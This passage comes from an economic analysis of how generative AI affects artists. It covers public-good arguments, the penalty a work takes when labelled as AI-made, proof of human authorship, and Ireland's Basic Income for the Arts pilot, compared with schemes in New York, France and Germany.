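Valuing a museum of fossils and stuffed animals is also quite different from valuing a living artist's work. Bille (2024), in *The values of cultural goods and cultural capital externalities*, argues that these surveys suit heritage, where much of the benefit comes from the thing existing, and contrasts heritage with institutions such as theatres. A Danish survey reported in *The Benefits and Attractiveness of Local Theatres* (2024) found that theatregoers cared what type of theatre their area had, while people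 who didn't go had no preference. If people who don't go don't mind whether the local theatre puts on comedy or Shakespeare, their support for it can't show whether they would mind AI writing the plays.

### Health, learning and community

It is hard to tell whether the arts improve health, learning or community life, because people who go to concerts and museums tend to be richer and healthier to begin with. They might do better than others even if the visits had no effect. The DCMS study found that visitors to cultural sites were more satisfied with their lives, but people who are already satisfied may be more likely to visit.

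To get better evidence of cause and effect, the researchers looked at cultural sites that had closed permanently. They asked whether closures affected the life satisfaction of people who knew about a site but didn't use it. These people hadn't chosen to stop visiting, so a fall in their satisfaction couldn't be the reason they stayed away. The study found no meaningful effect.

This doesn't contradict the £11.95 figure, because a loss worth about £12 a year is far too small to show up in a person's life satisfaction. It also doesn't show that visits are useless, since the test covered only non-users. A lottery that gave out free theatre tickets or music lessons at random would be a stronger test, because researchers could attribute later differences in health or school results to the tickets or lessons.

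Even a large benefit from creative work might not depend on professional artists. If singing in a choir makes people less lonely, it may be because they sing together, and it might not matter to them who wrote the song.

### Can a market replace artists who are worth keeping?

People who enjoy a mural on their way to work don't pay the painter, and one person's enjoyment doesn't reduce anyone else's. Economists call something with these two features a public good. The painter's fee depends on what the mural is worth to whoever commissioned it, so she can earn less than the value she creates.

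This is the basis of an argument against leaving the replacement of artists to the market. Suppose a café can hire an artist to paint its outside wall, or print a generated picture and stick it up. The artist could earn $2,000 elsewhere in the same time, so that is what the painted mural costs:

| | Painted mural | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the café | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $200 |
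| Café's net gain | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Value to passers-by | $1,500 | $500 |
| **Total net gain** | **$2,500** | **$1,800** |

The café chooses the generated picture because doing so leaves it $300 better off. Passers-by lose $1,000, so the overall loss is $700. In general, replacing an artist does more harm than good when the loss to people who don't pay is larger than the buyer's gain.

A grant of just over $300 towards the painted mural would change the café's decision and prevent the loss. Zawojska (2025) notes that benefits to people who don't attend are usually the main justification for subsidising the performing arts. Public income schemes for artists can serve the same purpose, though less directly.

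Low pay alone doesn't prove that artists create more value than they receive. Many accept low pay because they enjoy the work, and competition among them keeps fees down even when their work benefits nobody else. The argument also depends on the value of one additional work rather than the value of art as a whole. A town's first mural may delight thousands of people, while few would miss its hundredth. The DCMS surveys couldn't reliably value partial changes even to one famous museum, so such surveys are unlikely to be able to value one more novel or song.

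The best reply to the argument is that cheap pictures also reach people who would otherwise have had none. Suppose nine other cafés would never pay $2,000 for a mural but will pay $200 for a generated picture. If each picture brings the same benefits as the first, these cafés and their passers-by gain $16,200, far more than the $700 lost. In reality the gain would be smaller, because the tenth generated picture on a street adds less than the first, but it could still outweigh the loss.

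There is some evidence for such gains. Buyers of stock images got more variety after AI images arrived, and readers gained a small consumer surplus from AI books. Goldberg and Lam don't think their stock image results justify a ban on AI images, according to Stanford GSB. But Goldberg considers it "a real policy concern" that generated work might dominate these markets and crowd people out.

People can also benefit from making things themselves. Someone who can't play an instrument can now use AI to make a song for a friend's birthday. Many of Suno's users probably do something similar, since most of their tracks never reach the streaming services. Almost all adults already do something creative, so the tools mostly let them produce a polished result without years of practice. This may or may not be as satisfying as learning to play.

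The café example also assumes that passers-by prefer the painted mural. If they valued each mural at $1,500, the switch would produce a total gain of $300. So the case for protecting artists is much stronger if people get something from human work that they don't get from equally attractive generated work.

### What changes when people know that AI made it?

Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same work and telling only some of them that AI made it. Any difference between the two groups' ratings must come from the label, because the work is the same.

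*When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies of German-speaking listeners. In the first, which surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, most weren't averse to the idea of AI music. In the second, 425 people listened to electronic dance music in 2024, and those who knew AI had made it rated it no lower than those who didn't know.

The third study had 1,248 participants, all regular listeners to pop or electronic dance music. Some heard songs by people and others heard AI songs, with or without being told which. Most couldn't tell the difference. When they weren't told, they slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for the human ones. When told that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. The three economists write in ProMarket that pop listeners account for most of this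 effect. Pop fans may care more about the singer as a person, whereas dance music has long relied on machines and often has no singer. That would also explain why the second study found no penalty.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people (Lewis 2026, *Selling Advice*). Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had produced it, by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross. A better story could overcome a drop of that size. The researchers say it is an open question whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common.

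A label can also change what people get out of a work. In a study by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, people heard eight instrumental pieces, four by human composers and four by AI software. When the label named AI as the composer, listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories while the music played, even if a person had written it. Wu and Holmes think listeners assume that an AI composer wasn't trying to communicate anything. If so, part of the value of human art comes from the belief that someone was trying to communicate, and AI music can't give listeners that belief without misleading them about who made it, however good it sounds.

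### Do people pay more for human work?

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they were willing to pay more for human-made work than for AI-generated work. The share is much lower when the question is about a specific product. In a Nordic survey, 54 percent said they would prefer a music subscription with only human-made songs, but just 21 percent would pay more for it, according to Interspace Music's blog post *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026*.

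Even if 21 percent of a service's subscribers paid $2 on top of a $12 monthly fee, its revenue would rise by only 3.5 percent. That would make up for human musicians losing about 3 percent of plays to AI tracks, but not the much larger share that some forecasts expect.

People also don't always do what they say. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this with real money on 654 Americans. Everyone read the first part of the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half knew ChatGPT had written it, and the other half believed it was Brown's. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it and read on. Under this rule, people do best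 by giving their true maximum.

Readers who knew that ChatGPT had written the story gave it much lower marks, judging it less authentic and less deserving of publication, among other faults. But they offered to pay almost exactly as much to finish reading it as readers who didn't know, with a difference of 0.2 cents on an average of about 18 cents. The same was true of the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing.

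Labels could still affect sales. Across all readers, those who rated the story higher also offered more, and that relationship implies that the AI label should have cut offers by about 1.3 cents, or 7 percent. The study was too small to rule out a drop of that size. Participants had also read part of the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whereas a shopper decides whether to buy a book before getting involved in the plot.

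*Liking Without Endorsing* finds that knowing a song is by AI counts for less once people have heard it, because they then judge its quality more by how it sounds. The University of Dayton reports that this pattern didn't appear in a parallel test with poetry. If AI labels matter most before people try something, they could affect sales and clicks more than reviews.

Other experiments with real money have found a clear penalty. In auctions run by Mandel and Imas, people bid less for artworks they believed had involved AI, and even slight involvement lowered bids substantially. Pictures may differ from stories here because buyers own and display them and can tell visitors who made them. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a registered plan, sets out a larger test in which people will bid up to £12 of real money for small art prints and for mugs with haiku on them, knowing whether a person or AI created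 the design. The researchers will choose human and AI designs that people value about equally when they don't know the source, so a gap in the bids would be good evidence of a premium for human work.

Buyers don't always pay less for something they know AI made. In November 2024, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at auction for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. But the novelty of a robot artist probably explains much of that price, and the novelty would wear off if thousands of robots sold portraits.

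### When nobody says who made it

Most of the pictures, songs and posts that people come across have no reliable label showing whether a person or AI made them, so people have to judge for themselves. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a popular blog judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median reader got 60 percent right, compared with about 50 percent expected from random guessing.

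The readers also named their favourite picture. They had judged it human-made 77 percent of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures human-made only 55 percent of the time. The gap was similar whether a person or AI had made the favourite. People may take their own enjoyment as a sign that a human was involved, or they may enjoy a picture more because they already believe a human made it. The test can't separate these explanations, because readers chose their favourite after making all their guesses.

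Readers who disliked AI art often chose it anyway. Among those with the most negative opinion of it, 47 percent picked an AI-made favourite. Choosing at random would have produced 52 percent, because AI had made 26 of the 50 pictures. At every level of opinion about AI art, between a third and two-fifths of readers had an AI-made favourite that they believed was by a person. The people who submitted the AI pictures were experienced at making them, so a random AI picture would probably have appealed to fewer readers.

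A preference for human work can't help artists if buyers don't know which work is human, and that uncertainty can even drive artists out of a market. Suppose buyers would pay $20 for a print by a person and $5 for a generated one, but can't tell them apart. If half of the prints on sale are AI-generated, a buyer who knows this will pay about $12.50 for any of them. An artist who needs $15 to cover her time stops selling. Once only generated prints are left, the price falls to $5, and buyers who would have paid $20 for a human print can't find one. Artists with a known name or regular customers can escape this, but newcomers often can't.

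### Proof of human authorship

Several music services have begun to tell listeners whether a song was made with AI. According to Music Business Worldwide, Apple Music introduced tags for AI use in March 2026, and Spotify added AI credits soon afterwards. Both rely on record labels and distributors to disclose AI use. The sellers who would lose most from disclosing it have the strongest reason not to, so Deezer's system, which runs its own detector on every upload, is harder to cheat. Spotify has also introduced a "verified" badge for artists, and profiles that mainly represent AI-made music can't get one.

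In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue that governments should treat proof that a person made a work as something workers need to earn a living, not just as a luxury label for shoppers. They predict that cheap AI work will push down pay for competent, ordinary creative work, while buyers pay extra for a smaller amount of work they know a person made. They cite the auctions by Mandel and Imas as evidence, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown a lasting price premium and that the market for verified human work may support few livelihoods.

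History gives some reason to expect that. Hand-made goods now often cost more than factory-made ones, but McGurk and Khachaturov point out that factories reduced many hand workers' earnings and eventually displaced much of their trade. A premium for the remaining potters does little for those who had to give up.

Deciding what to certify is also hard. An illustrator might use a model to try out colours and then paint the picture herself. McGurk and Khachaturov suggest asking whether human judgment or authorship is part of what the customer is paying for, which would let her keep the label. But if buyers react as strongly to slight AI use as the auctions suggest, she has a reason to hide it. A strict rule would deny her the label.

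The cost of proof could matter as much as the definition. If checking how an artist made a picture costs $50, that is a minor expense on a $5,000 painting but more than the whole fee for a $40 commission. A single $50 certificate for the artist, valid on every platform, would cost her 50 cents a picture if she sold 100 pictures. But the certificate would prove only that she is a real person who can paint, not that she painted any particular picture.

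## Does precariousness make artists easier to displace?

Precarious artists are probably more likely to give up after losing income, but their poverty doesn't make clients more eager to replace them. The best evidence on how often insecurity drives artists out of the arts comes from Ireland, which chose artists at random to receive a basic income. After two years, 13.5 percent of the artists who hadn't been chosen had done no arts work in the past six months, compared with at most 5.5 percent of those who had. The basic income therefore kept some people in the arts, but most artists kept working without it, even though many couldn't afford basic necessities.

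### Losing work and leaving the profession

AI pushes an artist out only if a client uses a model instead of hiring her and she decides that the loss is reason enough to quit. Being poor mainly affects her decision to quit.

Precariousness can make an illustrator harder to displace, but only because she will work for less. If a publisher with a cheap image model will pay at most $250 for a cover, an illustrator with savings might hold out for $300 and lose the job, while one who is behind on her rent might accept $200 and keep it.

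An artist who badly needs the next job is also in a weak position to object when a client wants to use AI, and few artists have a union to object for them. Of the professional visual artists surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 38 percent worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12 percent were union members. Retraining is also harder for someone who can't afford unpaid time. *From Producing to Validating* argues that freelancers who are struggling to survive stop learning skills in depth just as the market pays less for the skills they already have.

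People who expect precarity to cause many exits point out that artists without savings can't wait for work to recover. An illustrator who loses two clients may have to take a full-time job and never come back. People who expect artists to persist reply that many already pay for their art with other work. If they put up with low pay because they want to make art, as the work-preference model assumes, they will probably go on making it when the pay gets worse. AI would then reduce paid work much more than it reduced the amount of art. The two arguments make different predictions:

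| | If small losses drive artists out | If artists fund their art from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | Many soon after income falls, especially among people without savings | Few stop making art, but fewer make a living from it |
| Hours on art | Fall to zero for those who leave | Fall a little as artists take on more outside work |
| New entrants | Fewer, because beginners can't afford the early years | Still plenty, most of them with another job |
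| Social background | Artists with family money increasingly dominate | Changes little among people who make art, but may narrow among those who live from it |

The prediction about social background is the hardest to test. Creative PEC's *Audiences and workforces* (2024) describes 40 years of research on the barriers that keep people out of work in arts, culture and heritage. A survey that found few working-class illustrators in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of an effect from AI, unless the working-class share had fallen faster in illustration than in a field less exposed to AI, such as dance.

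### A 20 percent loss for two artists

How much a fall in art income hurts depends on how much of a person's income comes from art. Suppose two illustrators each earn $30,000 a year by working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, at $15 an hour. One earns all of it from illustration. The other earns a quarter from illustration and the rest in a shop. Each needs $27,000 for essentials, and then illustration fees fall by 20 percent:

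| | All income from art | A quarter from art |
|---|---|---|
| Art income before | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| Loss | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Loss as a share of total income | 20% | 5% |
| Left after essentials | −$3,000 | $1,500 |
| Extra hours a week at $15 to make up the loss | 8 | 2 |

The full-time illustrator can restore her income to $30,000 by adding eight hours of shop work a week to her 40 hours of art. If she can't work more than 40 hours in total, she can earn that much only by giving up art altogether, because illustration now pays $12 an hour and the shop pays $15. If her fees had stayed the same and she had lost a fifth of her commissions instead, she could fill the eight free hours with shop work and keep illustrating for the other 32.

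The artists who earn least from art aren't necessarily the most likely to leave. Someone who makes $2,000 a year from her paintings has little art income to lose, while a successful illustrator with a mortgage and no other job may have to quit if her income falls. This would fit the finding that top-rated freelancers did no better than others after ChatGPT appeared. On Pixiv, illustrators' uploads fell relative to those of similar comic artists, and the drop was larger for commercial illustrators than for others, though the revival of comic fairs may explain some of that.

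A second job offers much less protection if AI can do that work too. Woronkowicz and Noonan, in *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*, give the example of a novelist who used to earn extra money from technical writing. If the part-time illustrator wrote advertising copy instead of working in a shop, and that income also fell by 20 percent, she would lose $6,000, the same amount as the full-time illustrator.

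### Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts

Ireland's pilot ran from August 2022 to February 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O’Donnell, 2024) describes how it worked. Applicants didn't have to be poor, but they had to provide two pieces of evidence of their work in the arts, such as proof of income from it, a press review or membership of a representative body. From 8,206 eligible applicants, the government randomly chose 2,000 to receive €325 a week and about 1,000 to serve as a control group. The weekly payment was taxable and didn't rise with inflation. Controls received €650 a year for filling in two surveys.

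The table compares the two groups at the start and two years later. The starting figures come mostly from Feldkircher and O’Donnell, and the later ones from Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) and RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts*.

| | Recipients, Oct 2022 | Recipients, Oct 2024 | Controls, Oct 2022 | Controls, Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week making work | 21.3 | Nearly 24 | 21.6 | 19 |
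| No arts work in past six months | 4–5.5% | 4–5.5% | 6% | 13.5% |
| Low pay had stopped them working in the arts | 28.4% | 16.8% | 30.7% | 34.3% |
| Could live from arts work alone | 22% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| Recently felt depressed or downhearted | 68% | 54% | 75% | 75% |

Only about half of the effect on hours spent making work came from recipients increasing their hours. The rest came from controls reducing theirs, so the payments prevented a loss of artists' time as well as adding to it. After one year, recipients spent almost eight more hours a week than controls on their practice, including research, training and administration. After two years, the difference was 11 hours. In the first year, recipients also worked 2.7 fewer hours a week outside the arts, relative to controls.

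The results on exits support both arguments to some extent. Creatives Unite puts the estimated effect at 6 percentage points. If that is right, the payments kept about 120 of the 2,000 recipients in arts work who would otherwise have stopped, at least for six months. Creatives Unite's *The Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland enables artists* quotes a dancer, one of 52 recipients interviewed for a separate study, who valued "not always feeling I have to leave my career".

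But 86.5 percent of the controls were still doing some arts work after two years, a high share for such a poor group. A year earlier, 54 percent of them had been unable to afford two or more of 11 basic items, such as adequate heating or a warm waterproof coat, compared with 17 percent of the general population. However, the survey counted unpaid work as arts work, so some of those who stayed may have lost all their paid work. Everyone in the study had also applied for an artists' scheme, which people already thinking of quitting were less likely to do.

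The payments greatly reduced hardship but didn't end it. The share of recipients who couldn't afford at least two basic items fell from over 56 percent to almost 30 percent in two years, still nearly double the national rate of 15.7 percent. Recipients also earned more from art and less from other work, and were 38 percentage points less likely to receive jobseekers' payments, according to the Government of Ireland. The share who could live from arts work alone also rose, but some recipients may have counted the payment as arts income because the tax system treats it as self-employed earnings.

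Recipients don't seem to have held out for higher fees, although they should have been able to if poverty forces artists to accept low ones. Between October 2022 and October 2023, their average commission price fell from €1,151 to €962, while the controls' rose from €1,080 to €1,114. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the Government of Ireland reports no effect on prices after two years either. Recipients were much less likely to say that low pay had kept them from working in the arts, but Feldkircher and O’Donnell point out that the payments might have let them either turn down badly paid jobs or afford to take the ones they liked. If some artists did each, the effects on prices could cancel out.

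Some evidence suggests that financial security gives artists time to adapt. After a year, recipients spent 2.2 more hours a week than controls on research and experimentation, and 0.7 more hours on training. Nobody has shown that the extra time helped them compete with AI.

Random selection makes these results much stronger than most evidence on artists' incomes, but the groups weren't perfectly matched. Only 27 people turned down the payments, while 408 turned down a place in the control group. Participants also filled in the first survey after learning which group they were in, so disappointment or relief could have affected the starting figures. Feldkircher and O'Donnell compared changes over time to reduce these problems. They also warn that participants had a reason to give answers that would help the scheme continue.

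### Was the pilot worth its cost?

A cost-benefit analysis by the consulting firm Alma Economics found that the pilot produced €1.39 in benefits for every €1 of public money. The yearly figures published by the Government of Ireland put the total cost at about €114 million. About €36 million of that came back in tax and €6 million in lower social welfare payments, which left a net cost of €72 million. These are the benefits for 2023 to 2025:

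| | Total | Per €1 of net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' wellbeing | €79.9m | €1.11 |
| Value to audiences | €16.9m | €0.24 |
| Extra income from arts work | €21.8m | €0.30 |
| Lost income from other work | −€19.2m | −€0.27 |
| Tax on additional income | €0.9m | €0.01 |
| **Total** | **€100.4m** | **€1.39** |

Without the gain in wellbeing, the benefits would be only €0.28 per €1. Almost all of the extra arts income replaced income from other work, so the ordinary economic return was small.

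Wellbeing is a real benefit, and the high rates of depression in the control group suggest there was a lot to gain. But its monetary value is hard to judge, and giving €325 a week to cleaners or carers on similar incomes might improve their wellbeing just as much. The analysis is therefore better evidence that regular payments help people who are short of money than that society gets a special return from supporting artists. The benefit most specific to art is its value to audiences, which is based on estimates of what people would pay to take part in culture. That value could shrink if audiences come to accept AI-generated work instead.

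### The Irish scheme in 2026

The government has replaced the pilot with a lasting scheme that again offers 2,000 places at €325 a week for three years. Hot Press' *New Basic Income for the Arts scheme to kick off* (2026) reports that artists can receive the money for only three years in every six, with payments tapering off over three months at the end. At the full rate, each recipient gets €16,900 a year before tax, so losing the payments could be a bigger shock than losing several clients.

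Applications opened on 15 April 2026 and closed on 12 May, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Minister O'Donovan invites applications for the New Basic Income for the Arts* (2026). More than 10,000 people applied. Loughlin (2026), in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'*, reports that 780 applicants were accepted in mid-October and another 450 in November. By 4 December the total was 1,247, according to Baker. Of the applicants ruled ineligible, 166 had appealed. The department had rejected 150 of those appeals and won't fill the remaining places until it has decided the other 16.

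As a result, some artists will wait until 2027 for the basic income, and unsuccessful applicants have called the process "maddening" (The Irish Times, *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding*, 2026). Money for all 2,000 places seems secure for now. Casey (2026), in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*, reports that the government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of artists' income support, slightly more than the €33.8 million that 2,000 full payments would cost.

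### New York, France and Germany

Other schemes protect artists against different risks:

| | What artists get | Who qualifies | If paid work dries up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €325 a week for three years | Artists chosen by lottery | Payments continue |
| New York | $1,000 a month for 18 months | Low-income artists chosen by weighted lottery | Payments continued |
| France | Unemployment benefit between jobs | Performers and technicians with enough hours | Benefit continues for a time, but artists can lose the right to renew it |
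| Germany | Help with health, care and pension insurance | Self-employed artists and writers with enough income | No replacement for lost income |

New York's program, which ended in 2024, is the closest comparison to Ireland's. Its recipients spent more time on art and less on other work, but their income from art did not measurably increase. *Guaranteed income improved artists' finances, innovation*, from the Brown School at Washington University in St. Louis, reports that they also became more financially stable and reduced their debts.

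Few of the New York artists stopped making art, whether or not they received the payments. Noonan and Woronkowicz found that 93.8 percent of unselected applicants had done some arts work in the past year, and that the payments raised this share by 3.2 percentage points. The share who had done none fell by roughly half, from about 6 percent to 3 percent. These figures include unpaid work, so, like the Irish ones, they show that people continued to make art but not whether they kept their customers.

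The New York figures probably understate how many artists gave up art. Only 23 percent of the unselected applicants answered the survey, compared with 56 percent of recipients, and those who had quit had less reason to reply. In Ireland, about 97 percent of the control group was still taking part after a year, so the Irish figures on how many quit are more reliable.

France's special unemployment insurance covers performers and technicians who move from one short contract to the next. They generally need 507 hours of work in 12 months to qualify. The scheme protects them well against ordinary gaps between jobs, but it can add to their losses when demand falls for a long time. An actor who works 600 hours a year and loses 20 percent of them is left with 480, so she could lose her benefit as well as the wages for those hours. An actor with 800 hours would still have 640 and keep the benefit.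 Some long-standing members get extra time to make up missing hours. The scheme doesn't cover novelists or freelance illustrators, who face some of the most direct competition from AI.

Germany's social fund for artists, the Künstlersozialkasse, insures self-employed artists and writers on roughly the same terms as employees. They pay about half of their contributions, and the federal government and the businesses that commission creative work pay the rest. Members generally have to earn more than €3,900 a year from self-employed creative work, although the fund allows a couple of years below that. Someone who earns €4,500 and loses a fifth of it would fall below the minimum.

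Businesses in Germany finance the fund through a levy of around 5 percent on artists' fees, so a €1,000 illustration costs a client about €1,050. A client who generates the picture with AI pays no levy. If many clients switch, the government has to either raise the levy, which makes human work more expensive, or find the money elsewhere.

Researchers measured the effects of Ireland's scheme by comparing participants with otherwise similar artists. They can't do this for the French and German schemes, which didn't choose members by lottery.

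### Can income schemes show whether demand is falling?

The Irish pilot began three months before ChatGPT's release and lasted until early 2026, but its main results can't show how AI affected artists. Any fall in demand for human work would have affected both recipients and the control group, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The control group's declining hours might partly reflect AI, but they might also reflect rising rents and prices. One artist in that group blamed "a lack of spaces and finances".

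An income scheme can also look successful while its recipients lose their clients. An illustrator who gets €325 a week might still draw for 24 hours a week even after her last client has switched to an image model. She would count as still working in the arts, and her wellbeing might well be better than that of someone in the control group, even though AI had replaced all her paid work.

Larger schemes to pay artists could increase competition for the remaining buyers. After two years, Irish recipients were completing an average of 3.9 more works than the control group every six months, or nearly 16,000 more a year across all recipients. Some of those works were probably short or never for sale, and 2,000 artists are too few to affect most prices. But if a government paid every artist while demand was falling, artists would be trying to sell more works to buyers who were spending less.

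The Irish data could support a better test, because the government recorded each applicant's main art form. Researchers could compare controls in fields that AI threatens directly, such as illustration and writing, with controls in dance and theatre. If the illustrators and writers stopped working sooner than the controls in dance and theatre, while recipients in illustration and writing stayed, that would be good evidence that insecure artists are more likely to quit when demand falls. With about 1,000 controls spread over many art forms, the test would detect only a large difference.
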